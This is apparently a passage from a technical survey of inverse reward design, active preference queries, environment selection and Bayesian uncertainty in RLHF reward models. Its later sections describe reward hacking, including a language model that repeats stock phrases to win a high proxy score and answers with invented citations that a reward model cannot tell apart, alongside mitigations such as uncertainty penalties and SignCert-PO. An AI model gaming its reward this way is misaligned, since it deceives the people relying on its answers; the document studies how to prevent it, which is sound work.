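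$$P(w \mid \text{all the proxies}) \;\propto\; P(w)\times L_1(w)\times L_2(w)\times\cdots\times L_N(w),$$

where $L_i(w)$ is the probability that a designer with true weights $w$ would write proxy $\tilde w_i$ for environment $\tilde M_i$.

Suppose Alice also tests the robot on a second map, where one route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell and another takes 6 steps over dirt. She can choose from the same six proxies as before, and she chooses one with lava at −10, which makes the robot take the dirt route. With beta at 1, she would choose this proxy with probability 0.500 if lava is truly worth −10, 0.032 if it is worth 0, and about 1 in 650,000 if it is worth +10. Her choice raises the probability that lava is worth −10 from 1/3 to 0.94 and reduces the standard deviation of the lava weight from 8.16 to 2.37. The probability that Alice minds grass stays at 0.892, whatever grass weight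 the second proxy has, because the second map has no grass.

A single proxy with grass at −3 and lava at −10 would have worked on both maps and, under the designer model, given exactly the same posterior as the separate proxies. Any advantage of separate proxies must therefore come from the designer, who may write them faster or with fewer mistakes.

The product is correct only if the designer, given the true reward, writes each proxy by considering only the environment it is meant for. Designers who copy weights from one map to the next break this assumption. If Alice reused her grass proxy on a second lawn without thinking about it, the robot would count one decision twice and raise its probability that she minds grass from 0.892 to 0.985.

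Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people they recruited online. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid worlds, none of which contained every terrain. In the second study, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Everyone tried both processes. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found separate design much easier.

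Some of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference, which ordinary reward design doesn't use. To check, they ran the same inference on the jointly designed proxies. This lowered regret, but separate design still did significantly better, so people seem to write better proxies when they deal with one environment at a time. The robot planned with the posterior mean throughout, so risk aversion didn't affect the result.

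Further studies looked for the conditions under which the advantage fades:

- With five terrains in total, separate design was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of them. With two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. In both cases the two processes did about equally well.
- Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Its regret was lower overall across these set sizes.
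- When only a few reward functions could produce the desired route in each environment, the improvement in regret was no longer significant.

Demanding environments, where few reward functions work, take longer to design for but provide more evidence, because finding a function that works rules out most of the others. Regret in new environments was lower after training on demanding ones.

The task in these studies was probably easier than real reward design. Ratner and colleagues needed a known true reward, so they showed participants the trajectory that reward produced and asked them to reproduce it. A real designer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

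### Asking about options that are not the best

A designer who writes a proxy reward for an environment mainly reveals which behaviour is best there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gets more information from the same environment by having the designer answer a series of questions. Each question offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the behaviour they like most.

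The paper's example is a program that books flights. Alice cares about price, and would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight (red-eye) flight. The table adds details for three flights to make the arithmetic work.

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Alice's true reward | Reward for price and stops | Reward for price only | Reward for price and red-eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
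| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 | −11 | −6 | −9 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 | −7 | −7 | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 | −13 | −8 | −8 |

Alice's first reward counts only price, and the program books the $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stops, and the program books the $7 flight. That is the flight she wants, so she leaves the reward as it is. But she has forgotten about red-eyes. If the program later has to choose between a nonstop red-eye for $6 and a nonstop daytime flight for $8, it will book the red-eye, although she would rather pay the extra $2.

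The program learns very little about red-eyes from her proxy, because the $7 flight is the best of the three whether she minds them or not. It can learn more by leaving stops out and asking her to choose between the last two reward functions in the table. One leads the program to book the $6 flight, and the other leads it to book the $8 flight. She likes neither flight, but both have one stop, so her choice depends only on whether avoiding a red-eye is worth $2 to her.

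Asking the designer again which of $n$ proxies is best would not help much. A perfectly reliable designer would give the same answer every time, and there are only $n$ possible answers. Asking the designer to compare the proxies two at a time can reveal their complete order, which has up to $n!$ possibilities. For five proxies, that is up to 120 possible orders, compared with 5 possible answers to the original question.

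#### Measuring what a question is worth

The program chooses the question with the highest *expected information gain*. Let $Q$ be the set of proxies on offer, $D$ the earlier questions and answers, and $\tilde w$ the designer's next answer. The gain is

$$I(Q) = H[\tilde w \mid Q, D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(r\mid D)}\,H[\tilde w \mid Q, r],$$

where $H$ is entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term measures how uncertain the program is about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward, which comes only from the designer's unreliability.

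Suppose the red-eye penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3 dollars, and beta is 1. Alice would choose the $8 flight over the $6 red-eye with probability 0.12 if the penalty is 0 and 0.73 if it is 3. The entropy of her choice is 0.98 bits when the penalty is unknown and would average 0.68 bits if it were known, so her answer gives 0.30 bits of information about the penalty on average. If she picks the $8 flight, the probability that the penalty is 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

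Comparing the $6 and $7 flights would give no information about the penalty, because both are red-eyes and Alice prefers the $7 one by 4 points under either penalty. A choice between two identical flights would also give none. Its answer is completely unpredictable, so a program that used only the first term would rank this question highest, but the second term cancels the first.

Finding the best question exactly is impractical because a pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million sets of five. *Active Inverse Reward Design* therefore builds each question greedily, starting from one proxy and repeatedly adding the proxy that most increases the information gain. This takes a few hundred evaluations. In the experiments, greedy questions worked as well as the best of 10,000 random ones.

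#### How well the questions worked

The experiments used a flight task with 100 flights and 20 features, and a grid in which a robot had to approach some objects and avoid others. After each answer, the program planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments, and the experimenters measured its regret.

One experiment drew the proxies in each question at random to isolate the effect of question size. Large questions did better at first, but after about five questions, small ones had lower regret than full IRD, which offers every proxy each time. By then the program had mostly found the best training behaviour, and further progress depended on comparing worse behaviours. Choosing the questions actively lowered regret much further, particularly towards the end, when a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained.

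The paper also tried *feature queries*, in which the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the program fixes the rest at values that make the answer informative. For example, Alice could move a slider for the weight on red-eyes and watch the booked flight change. One slider covers many proxies without listing them. These queries did well even with a single free weight, including when the true reward was quadratic.

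A program, not people, generated the answers to these questions from the designer model, using the same beta that the inference assumed. Its answers did not get worse as the questions got longer. Real people would probably find long lists harder, which would increase the advantage of small questions. They might also struggle to compare two kinds of bad behaviour, which could reduce it. The simulations can't show whether the advantage would grow or shrink with real people.

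### Questions for real people

Two recent projects tested similar ideas with real users, though they started from demonstrations instead of written rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been busy watching the cup. The demonstrations look the same in either case.

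The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulations where the feature matters and where it doesn't. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If a person still ignores a named feature, such as a laptop, they probably don't care about it. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the features than when it gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour.

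In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which take less physical effort. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, discard what they seemed to reveal about neglected ones, and push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The usual information-gain rule then selects questions about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. In simulation, this recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups.

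Twelve people then answered ten questions per task. The altered prior significantly improved the learned reward, as did a short explanation of what to pay attention to, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. But the robot had certain information about which features earlier teaching had neglected, so the study did not test what happens when those features are misidentified.

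A drawback of the explanations is that a person who attends only to the laptop doesn't show how important it is relative to keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few explained questions and later declined. Some participants disliked being restricted to a single feature for much the same reason. Once the robot has a rough idea of the neglected weight, it should probably ask about other features too.

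None of this would help with lava on Alice's first map, where no route crosses any.

### Choosing the environment

No question about a fixed environment can provide information about the reward weight of a feature that never varies there, so the belief about that weight stays at its prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* proposes designing new environments as a remedy.

He and Dragan developed this into a method they call Assisted Reward Design. The designer writes a proxy for the first environments, and the robot updates its posterior. The robot then proposes another environment, the designer revises the proxy or writes a new one for that environment alone, and the cycle repeats. The value of a candidate environment $M$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior:

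$$f(M) = H[w \mid D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid D, \tilde w_M]\big].$$

Here $D$ is the evidence so far and $\tilde w_M$ is the proxy the designer would write for $M$. The robot doesn't know which proxy the designer will write, so it averages over the possible ones. To save computation, He and Dragan assume that a designer with true weights $w$ would write exactly $w$.

After Alice gives her first proxy, her robot could ask for another on the same map or on the second map, which has lava. Under the full designer model, another proxy for the first map would provide 0.33 bits of information, all about grass. A proxy for the lava map would provide 0.82 bits, all about lava, because the two routes on that map cross different numbers of lava cells.

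#### The driving experiments

In the test task, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway, past two other cars and two traffic cones. Moving the cars and cones produced about 274,000 possible development environments. He and Dragan compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones.

With simulated designers, the information-gain method had significantly lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer wrote one proxy for all the environments so far or a separate one for each new environment. Crowding was a poor guide to which environments would be informative, because crowded roads tended to look alike and earlier proxies had often dealt with them already. In one informative environment, the road was nearly empty, but the current reward made the car crash.

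The method tends to find failures without searching for them directly, because the candidate rewards in the posterior disagree most in situations where the current proxy has not been tested. In those situations, a proxy that leads to behavior scoring well under only one candidate is likely to look wrong to the designer.

They also ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards for their preferred driving style over four rounds. Because there was no true reward to compare against, they counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards from the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the environments this method proposed as those where their current reward was most likely to go wrong.

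In several of the highest-rated environments, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it only just missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations, which is common in industry, would not have found these cases, although they were useful for finding out how close is too close.

The method can propose only environments that somebody has made available. Alice's robot can't propose a map with lava if her simulator has none. All the driving environments contained the same kinds of object in different positions, so the experiments show that the method can find unusual arrangements, but not whether it would find a forgotten kind of terrain. He and Dragan say the method works best when the development set covers everything the robot may meet later. When it doesn't, the robot can at least send Alice the scene that confuses it and ask for a proxy that works there.

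#### Newer tests and a theorem

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and the question together. It draws several plausible rewards from the posterior, plans a route for each, and looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, and repeats the process.

Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with this method and with two alternatives. One alternative compared routes in a fixed environment, and the other compared random routes in random environments. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the reward participants were told to express.

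| Task | Chosen environment | Random environments | Fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The fixed-environment method also generated its routes differently, so the environment does not explain the whole gap. But in simulation, removing the choice of environment from the full method lowered its accuracy or slowed it down in all three tasks. The advantage over random environments was not statistically significant for the table task, and in the simulated delivery task random environments did about as well. Participants found the chosen comparisons easier to judge and less tiring, which may matter as much as accuracy to a busy designer.

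There is now some theory to explain why fixed environments stall. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that learning from demonstrations in a single environment can fail when the environment changes slightly, even with abundant data, and proposed choosing the environments adaptively. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the resulting error. Suppose the learner sees $n$ batches of $m$ demonstrations, after an initial period of trying each available environment in turn. Its regret in some other environment $P$ is then at most of the order

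$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\,B^2,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The number $d_U$ counts the independent directions in the space of weights that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar count that allows for noise. $B$ limits the size of the weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how far good behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals.

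More demonstrations shrink the first part of the bound but not the second. If lava matters in $P$ and appears in none of the other environments, further demonstrations don't help, however many there are. The theorem concerns demonstrations by an expert whose reliability the learner knows, but the argument about lava also applies to proxies, because their likelihood also depends only on the similarities and differences between routes in training.

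In experiments with simulated experts, actively choosing environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five compared with the alternatives. One task used 100 random mazes, and the program often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. These were useful because an expert who wandered at random in them revealed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same. Active choice made no difference when the available environments were all equivalent.

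### When the proxies conflict

More evidence helps only if the robot combines it sensibly. Two proxies with different weights do not necessarily conflict, because one true reward may explain the behaviour that each produces. But sometimes no candidate reward explains both, usually because the robot has misinterpreted at least one of them.

Multiplying likelihoods can then give a badly wrong posterior. Suppose one source puts the lava weight at −10 and another puts it at +10, each with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. Under a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The robot is now more confident than it would have been with either source alone, even though 0 is 10 of the sources' standard deviations away from each estimate.

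Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice telling a household robot that she wants avocado toast, when in the past she has nearly always eaten cake. Perhaps she wants to eat better and gives in to temptation, or perhaps she mentioned toast to impress her friends. They don't try to decide which source is right. They want the robot to retreat to a broader distribution, and they set four requirements for it:

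1. **Mixed weights.** If each source has a few wrong weights, the truth may take some weights from one and some from the other. Every such mixture should have some probability.
2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source says that Alice cares mostly about the price of a flight and the other says mostly about its length, the distribution should include rewards that favour the compromises in between.
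3. **Informativeness.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately.
4. **Balance.** The behaviour that each source favours should come up about equally often.

Their algorithm, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), combines behaviour instead of averaging weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it takes three steps:

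1. Draw a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first input reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set with maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of the maximum entropy method for sequential decisions.

The fitted reward reproduces the average feature totals of the simulated set. Those totals lie on a straight line between the totals from the two input rewards, and since the true reward is linear in the features, its lowest value on that line is at one of the ends. A robot that follows any reward drawn by MIRD therefore earns at least as much true reward on average as one that follows the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee applies to the environment that MIRD used, and to a robot that plans with the amount of randomness that the fitting method assumes.

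MIRD meets the strong version of the third requirement and the fourth, but fails the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates trajectories from every mixture of the two sets of weights. It meets the first two requirements, but only a weaker version of the third. The number of mixtures doubles with each weight on which the inputs differ, so 20 such weights give over a million. The paper compared both versions with five simpler methods.

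| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour that the inputs share | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | no | no | if they agree completely | no |
| Gaussian around their average | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weighted averages of the two | no | no | if they agree completely | roughly |
| Weighted averages of all mixtures | yes | yes | if all mixtures agree | roughly |
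| Any mixture, equally likely | yes | no | if all mixtures agree | yes |
| MIRD | no | no | feature by feature | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | if all mixtures agree | yes |

No method has every desirable property, as the harder kitchen case shows. The sources disagree about cake and toast, but both mildly favour pasta. Neither source alone would lead the robot to make pasta, so MIRD rules pasta out and the robot makes dough. Under MIRD-IF, the robot leaves the flour unused. If the sources are right about at least what they agree on, MIRD lets the robot make progress while MIRD-IF delays it unnecessarily, but only MIRD-IF lets the robot still recover if the sources share a mistake.

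The other tests mostly went as expected from the table. When both sources favoured cake, the robot made it under every method except the Gaussian one. The Gaussian distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that the value is negative, so the cautious robot would not bake. When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at less than 1, adding the rewards always led to toast because its number was larger. MIRD and MIRD-IF are less prone to this because they compare what the rewards lead the robot to do.

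These results come from one toy kitchen environment with five random seeds per case. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test how well the distributions work as a starting point for questions, although that is one of the two uses they had in mind. MIRD-IF seems the better choice for a robot that can ask questions, because the answers can't restore a possibility that the distribution has already excluded.

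### Which evidence to ask for

A robot can tell what kind of evidence it needs by comparing the routes available in the environments where it already has proxies. If some of these routes differ in the feature it is uncertain about, questions about those environments can help; otherwise, it needs a new environment.

| What the robot is unsure about | How to recognise it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
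| How much a tested feature matters | The best route depends on its weight, but the designer may have slipped | More proxies or answers in the same environment |
| A preference that the best route hides | Other routes differ in the feature | A choice between two inferior routes |
| A feature missing from training, or two that always varied together | No routes separate the possibilities | A proxy or an answer in an environment that does |
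| Which of two sources to believe | No candidate explains both | A choice on which the sources disagree, starting from a broad distribution |
| Something that no candidate can express | The designer's choices look improbable under every candidate, or there is no sign at all | New features or a richer set of candidates |

Alice's robot is in the third row. Its map already has one route with lava and one without, so it can ask her which she prefers without inventing a new environment. With beta at 1, a robot that acts on her answer and then maximises average reward can expect a total of about −1.72, compared with −7 for taking the safe route without asking. Knowing the exact lava weight would raise the expected total only to −1.67. Her answer may not reveal whether lava is worth 0 or +10, but route C is better in both cases.

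## Applying the idea to learned reward models

Developers of language models rarely write the reward function by hand. Instead, they ask people to compare pairs of answers to a prompt, train a neural network called a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model is the proxy, and it can fail as Alice's function did. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a language model that was trained for too long against a reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the language model repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model that stood in for the true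 reward scored it −0.9.

### What carries over and what is lost

The usual likelihood for a comparison is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If a person sees answers $y^+$ and $y^-$ to prompt $x$, the probability that they prefer $y^+$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

This is the exponential choice rule from the designer model, with two options and beta fixed at 1. The normaliser has only two terms and needs no planning, which removes IRD's worst computational problem. A constant added to every reward still cancels.

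For a learned reward model, the posterior is usually over the network's parameters, given people's comparisons of answers. The compared answers take the place of the training environment. If they never differed in some respect, many parameter settings fit the comparisons equally well, but the scores from those settings should diverge on new answers that do differ in that respect. An ordinary reward model gives a single score, which does not show this divergence. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the score may be overconfident outside the training data, where optimisation favours answers that exploit the model's errors.

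IRD uses the fact that Alice watched her robot in a known environment and was satisfied. Developers of learned reward models also test the language models trained with them, and sometimes choose among several reward models, but the methods below don't use those choices. The prior is also harder to judge for a learned reward model. Alice can say whether a penalty of 20 for lava is plausible, but nobody can say whether the value of one weight among thousands in a neural network is plausible.

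Disagreement among reward models also doesn't always grow with distance from the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that language models with more conservative initial training gave answers closer to the reward model's training data, but uncertainty across an ensemble of reward models was higher for those answers.

### A Gaussian posterior over the last layer

Most reward models end in a linear step. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$, called an *embedding*, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$. The simplest Bayesian method keeps the rest of the network fixed and gives the weights $\theta$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$.

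The exact posterior has no convenient form. A *Laplace approximation* replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, $\hat\theta$, and takes the width from the curvature of the log posterior there. The curvature matrix, or *Hessian*, is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice that the person made in comparison $i$. The covariance is $H^{-1}$, so a new answer has

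$$\text{mean reward } \hat\theta^\top z, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

This is the variance formula for linear rewards, with the embedding as the features.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $\lambda$ is 1, and 400 comparisons involve answers that differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. If every $p_i$ is close to a half, $H$ has about 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the second weight's standard deviation stays at its prior value of 1, as it does for the weight on lava. The reward of an answer with a 3 in the second position therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.

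The choice of reference point still matters. For example, two answers with embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3) each have a very uncertain reward, but their second coordinates cancel in a comparison, so the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.10. A system choosing between them should use the difference between the embeddings, $z - z'$, in the formula, not the two separate standard deviations.

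### Uncertainty in more of the network

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large network. It freezes each original weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, which is the product of two much smaller matrices. Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to these corrections. They treat the reward as linear in the adapter weights near their trained values, which gives a variance of

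$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and $\Sigma$ is their approximate posterior covariance. The gradient takes the place of the embedding, so the uncertainty can come from many layers.

An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained reward models, and the standard deviation of their scores serves as the measure of uncertainty. The members may be whole networks, separate adapters, or small networks on top of a shared embedding. *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble with one network by switching off random parts of it each time it scores an answer. Neither method samples from the exact posterior, so the disagreement between scores depends partly on how much the training procedure made the members differ.

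*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by training one model to predict several quantiles of the reward. It measures uncertainty by the distance between the quantiles, and adjusts these intervals with conformal prediction, a method that guarantees how often they contain the true value. That guarantee normally requires new answers to resemble the calibration data, which is hard to ensure while training is changing the language model.

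### Penalising uncertain answers

Yang and colleagues tested their method in *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a proxy reward model picks one. They subtracted a penalty of either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$ from each proxy score. The proxy had 70 million parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and they sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the larger reward model's score for the chosen answers eventually fell as $n$ grew. Both penalties helped considerably, and the variance penalty, $k\Lambda$, was perhaps slightly better. An ensemble also beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

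The formula for the combined method assumes that the members' errors are independent. With five members that each have a standard deviation of 1, it gives the average score a standard deviation of 0.45. If the members all make the same error, the correct standard deviation is still 1.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common penalties from one expression:

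$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The average is over the distribution of rewards for one answer, and $\tau$ controls how cautious $\tilde r$ is. $\tilde r$ approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the lowest reward in the ensemble as $\tau$ falls to zero. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, so the variance penalty is exact in that case.

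The variance penalty can be a poor approximation otherwise. Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer 5 points and two give it −5. With $\tau$ at 10, the exact expression gives 2.05 and the variance penalty gives 2.11. With $\tau$ at 1, the exact expression gives −3.4 and the variance penalty gives −5.9, which is lower than any member's score. Small ensembles also add noise. With five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

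Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ by default to the *KL coefficient*, which sets the strength of the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the original language model. They allow the two values to differ, and in practice the values probably should. With $\tau$ set to a realistic KL coefficient of 0.01, the uncertainty penalty would be $50\sigma^2$, so an answer with a standard deviation of only 0.2 would lose 2 points.

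Scoring each answer by its lowest plausible reward can also produce ties. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which some plausible reward functions give the first of two answers 1 and the second 0, while others do the reverse. The lowest reward is 0 for both answers, so the rule cannot identify the good one.

### RewardUQ: comparing the uncertainty estimates

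Most studies use one method of estimating uncertainty and evaluate only the final language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) directly compares the uncertainty estimates from four methods: a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble of 20 small networks on a shared embedding, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout with 20 random masks. It trains each on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparison pairs, and tests them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

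Each method gives every answer an interval. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, $c_T$ the share that it gets right confidently, and $c_F$ the share that it gets wrong confidently. The main score is

$$\frac{c_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{c_F}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

A model that is right on 80% of comparisons, confidently right on 48% and confidently wrong on 4% scores 0.57 − 0.11 = 0.46. The overlap rule has the reference-point problem described above. It would count the comparison between answers (1, 3) and (0, 3) as unconfident, although the model is nearly certain which is better.

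No method scored best in every setting. The starting network and its size mattered most. Some models started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model, and others from a version already fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Models that started from the fine-tuned version did better, especially with the two methods that keep the embedding fixed. When models started from Qwen 3 itself, those two methods did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which also adapt the network. The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the 62,000-pair dataset. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

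*RewardUQ* also measured calibration. It grouped comparisons by predicted probability and averaged the gap between the prediction and how often people made that choice. The average gap was usually below 0.10. A similar measure, which counts only how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

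These figures do not show that the posterior has the right width. To save computation, the Bayesian method leaves out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, which are never more than a quarter. This at least halves the standard deviation in directions that the comparisons cover well. In those directions, its intervals extend at most half the correct standard deviation each way, so they would contain the true reward at most 38% of the time even if the Gaussian were exact. The calibration measure can still be low because it is computed from averages over groups of comparisons, not from individual rewards. *RewardUQ* did not train any language models against these rewards, so it does not show which method would work best in training.

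### Checking whether an update points the right way

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, test a method in training. Their algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. They argue that reward hacking often happens because the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong.

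They measure how far the last layer's weights would have to move to flip it. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage $A_j$ of answer $j$ changes by $\delta^\top(z_j-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the group's average embedding. A change of length $\epsilon$ can therefore alter the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\|z_j-\bar z\|$, and the shortest change that can flip the sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|z_j-\bar z\|}.$$

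The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 2 and lies 4 units from the average embedding, while another has an advantage of 1 and lies 1 unit away. Dividing advantage by distance gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.5 and 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, the advantages become 0.4 and 0.6, so the answer closer to the average now has more influence. If $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the multiplier is negative and the update for that answer reverses.

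The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger model preferred to a reference answer. BSPO discourages answers that the original model would rarely give. AdvPO allows for unfavourable values of the reward model's last-layer weights, using a matrix built from that model's training data.

| Method | Reddit, Pythia 1B | Reddit, Qwen 1.5B | Reddit, Pythia 2.8B | Reddit, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
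|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No protection | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO scored highest in five of the six settings, though some margins are within the variation between runs. The ensemble did worse than using no protection in all four Reddit settings. Its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but full-sized members did no better in the one setting where Ono and colleagues tried them.

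Every method's settings were chosen using the stronger model's judgements, which stand in for the true reward and would not be available in practice. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. When the reward model was trained on 20 times as many comparisons, which made it overfit, unprotected training reached 64% while SignCert-PO reached at most 56%.

Most of the benefit also came from ignoring small advantages. In the first Reddit setting, a version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, compared with 21.0% without protection and 60.0% for the full method. Adding the distance between embeddings therefore accounted for about 6 of the 39 points gained.

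#### The Bayesian version

Ono and colleagues also work out what a Laplace posterior over the last layer would imply. The advantage would be Gaussian with mean $A_j$ and standard deviation

$$s_j = \sqrt{(z_j-\bar z)^\top H^{-1}(z_j-\bar z)},$$

and the probability that its sign is wrong would be $\Phi(-|A_j|/s_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Training on the posterior mean would be the same as unprotected training, just as planning with the average reward ignores the spread. Replacing the ball of possible weight changes with an ellipsoid shaped by $H$ turns $\Delta_j$ into $|A_j|/s_j$.

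The ellipsoid contains information that the ball lacks. In the two-number example, suppose two answers each have an advantage of 1 and lie 1 unit from the average embedding. One differs from the average in the first number, which 400 comparisons tested, and the other in the second number, which none tested. SignCert-PO gives both answers a $\Delta_j$ of 1. Under the Laplace posterior, the chance that the advantage has the wrong sign is negligible for the first answer and 16% for the second. But computing $H$ requires the reward model's training data, which developers who use somebody else's model often lack. The comparison is purely mathematical, so it is unclear how much the extra information would help in training.

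### Exploits that use a missing feature

The main objection to a Gaussian on the last layer is that it assumes the embedding captures the relevant features. If a reward model's embedding does not encode whether a cited source exists, an answer with an invented citation has the same embedding as an otherwise identical answer with a real one, so both get the same mean and standard deviation. Alice's robot had this problem when a classifier labelled lava as target.

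More comparisons do not help while the embedding stays fixed. If two answers differ only in whether the citation is real, and the embedding does not capture that difference, $z^+-z^-$ is zero and the pair adds nothing to $H$. The model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, however consistently people prefer the real citation. This mismatch can reveal the gap, but only if someone collects such pairs.

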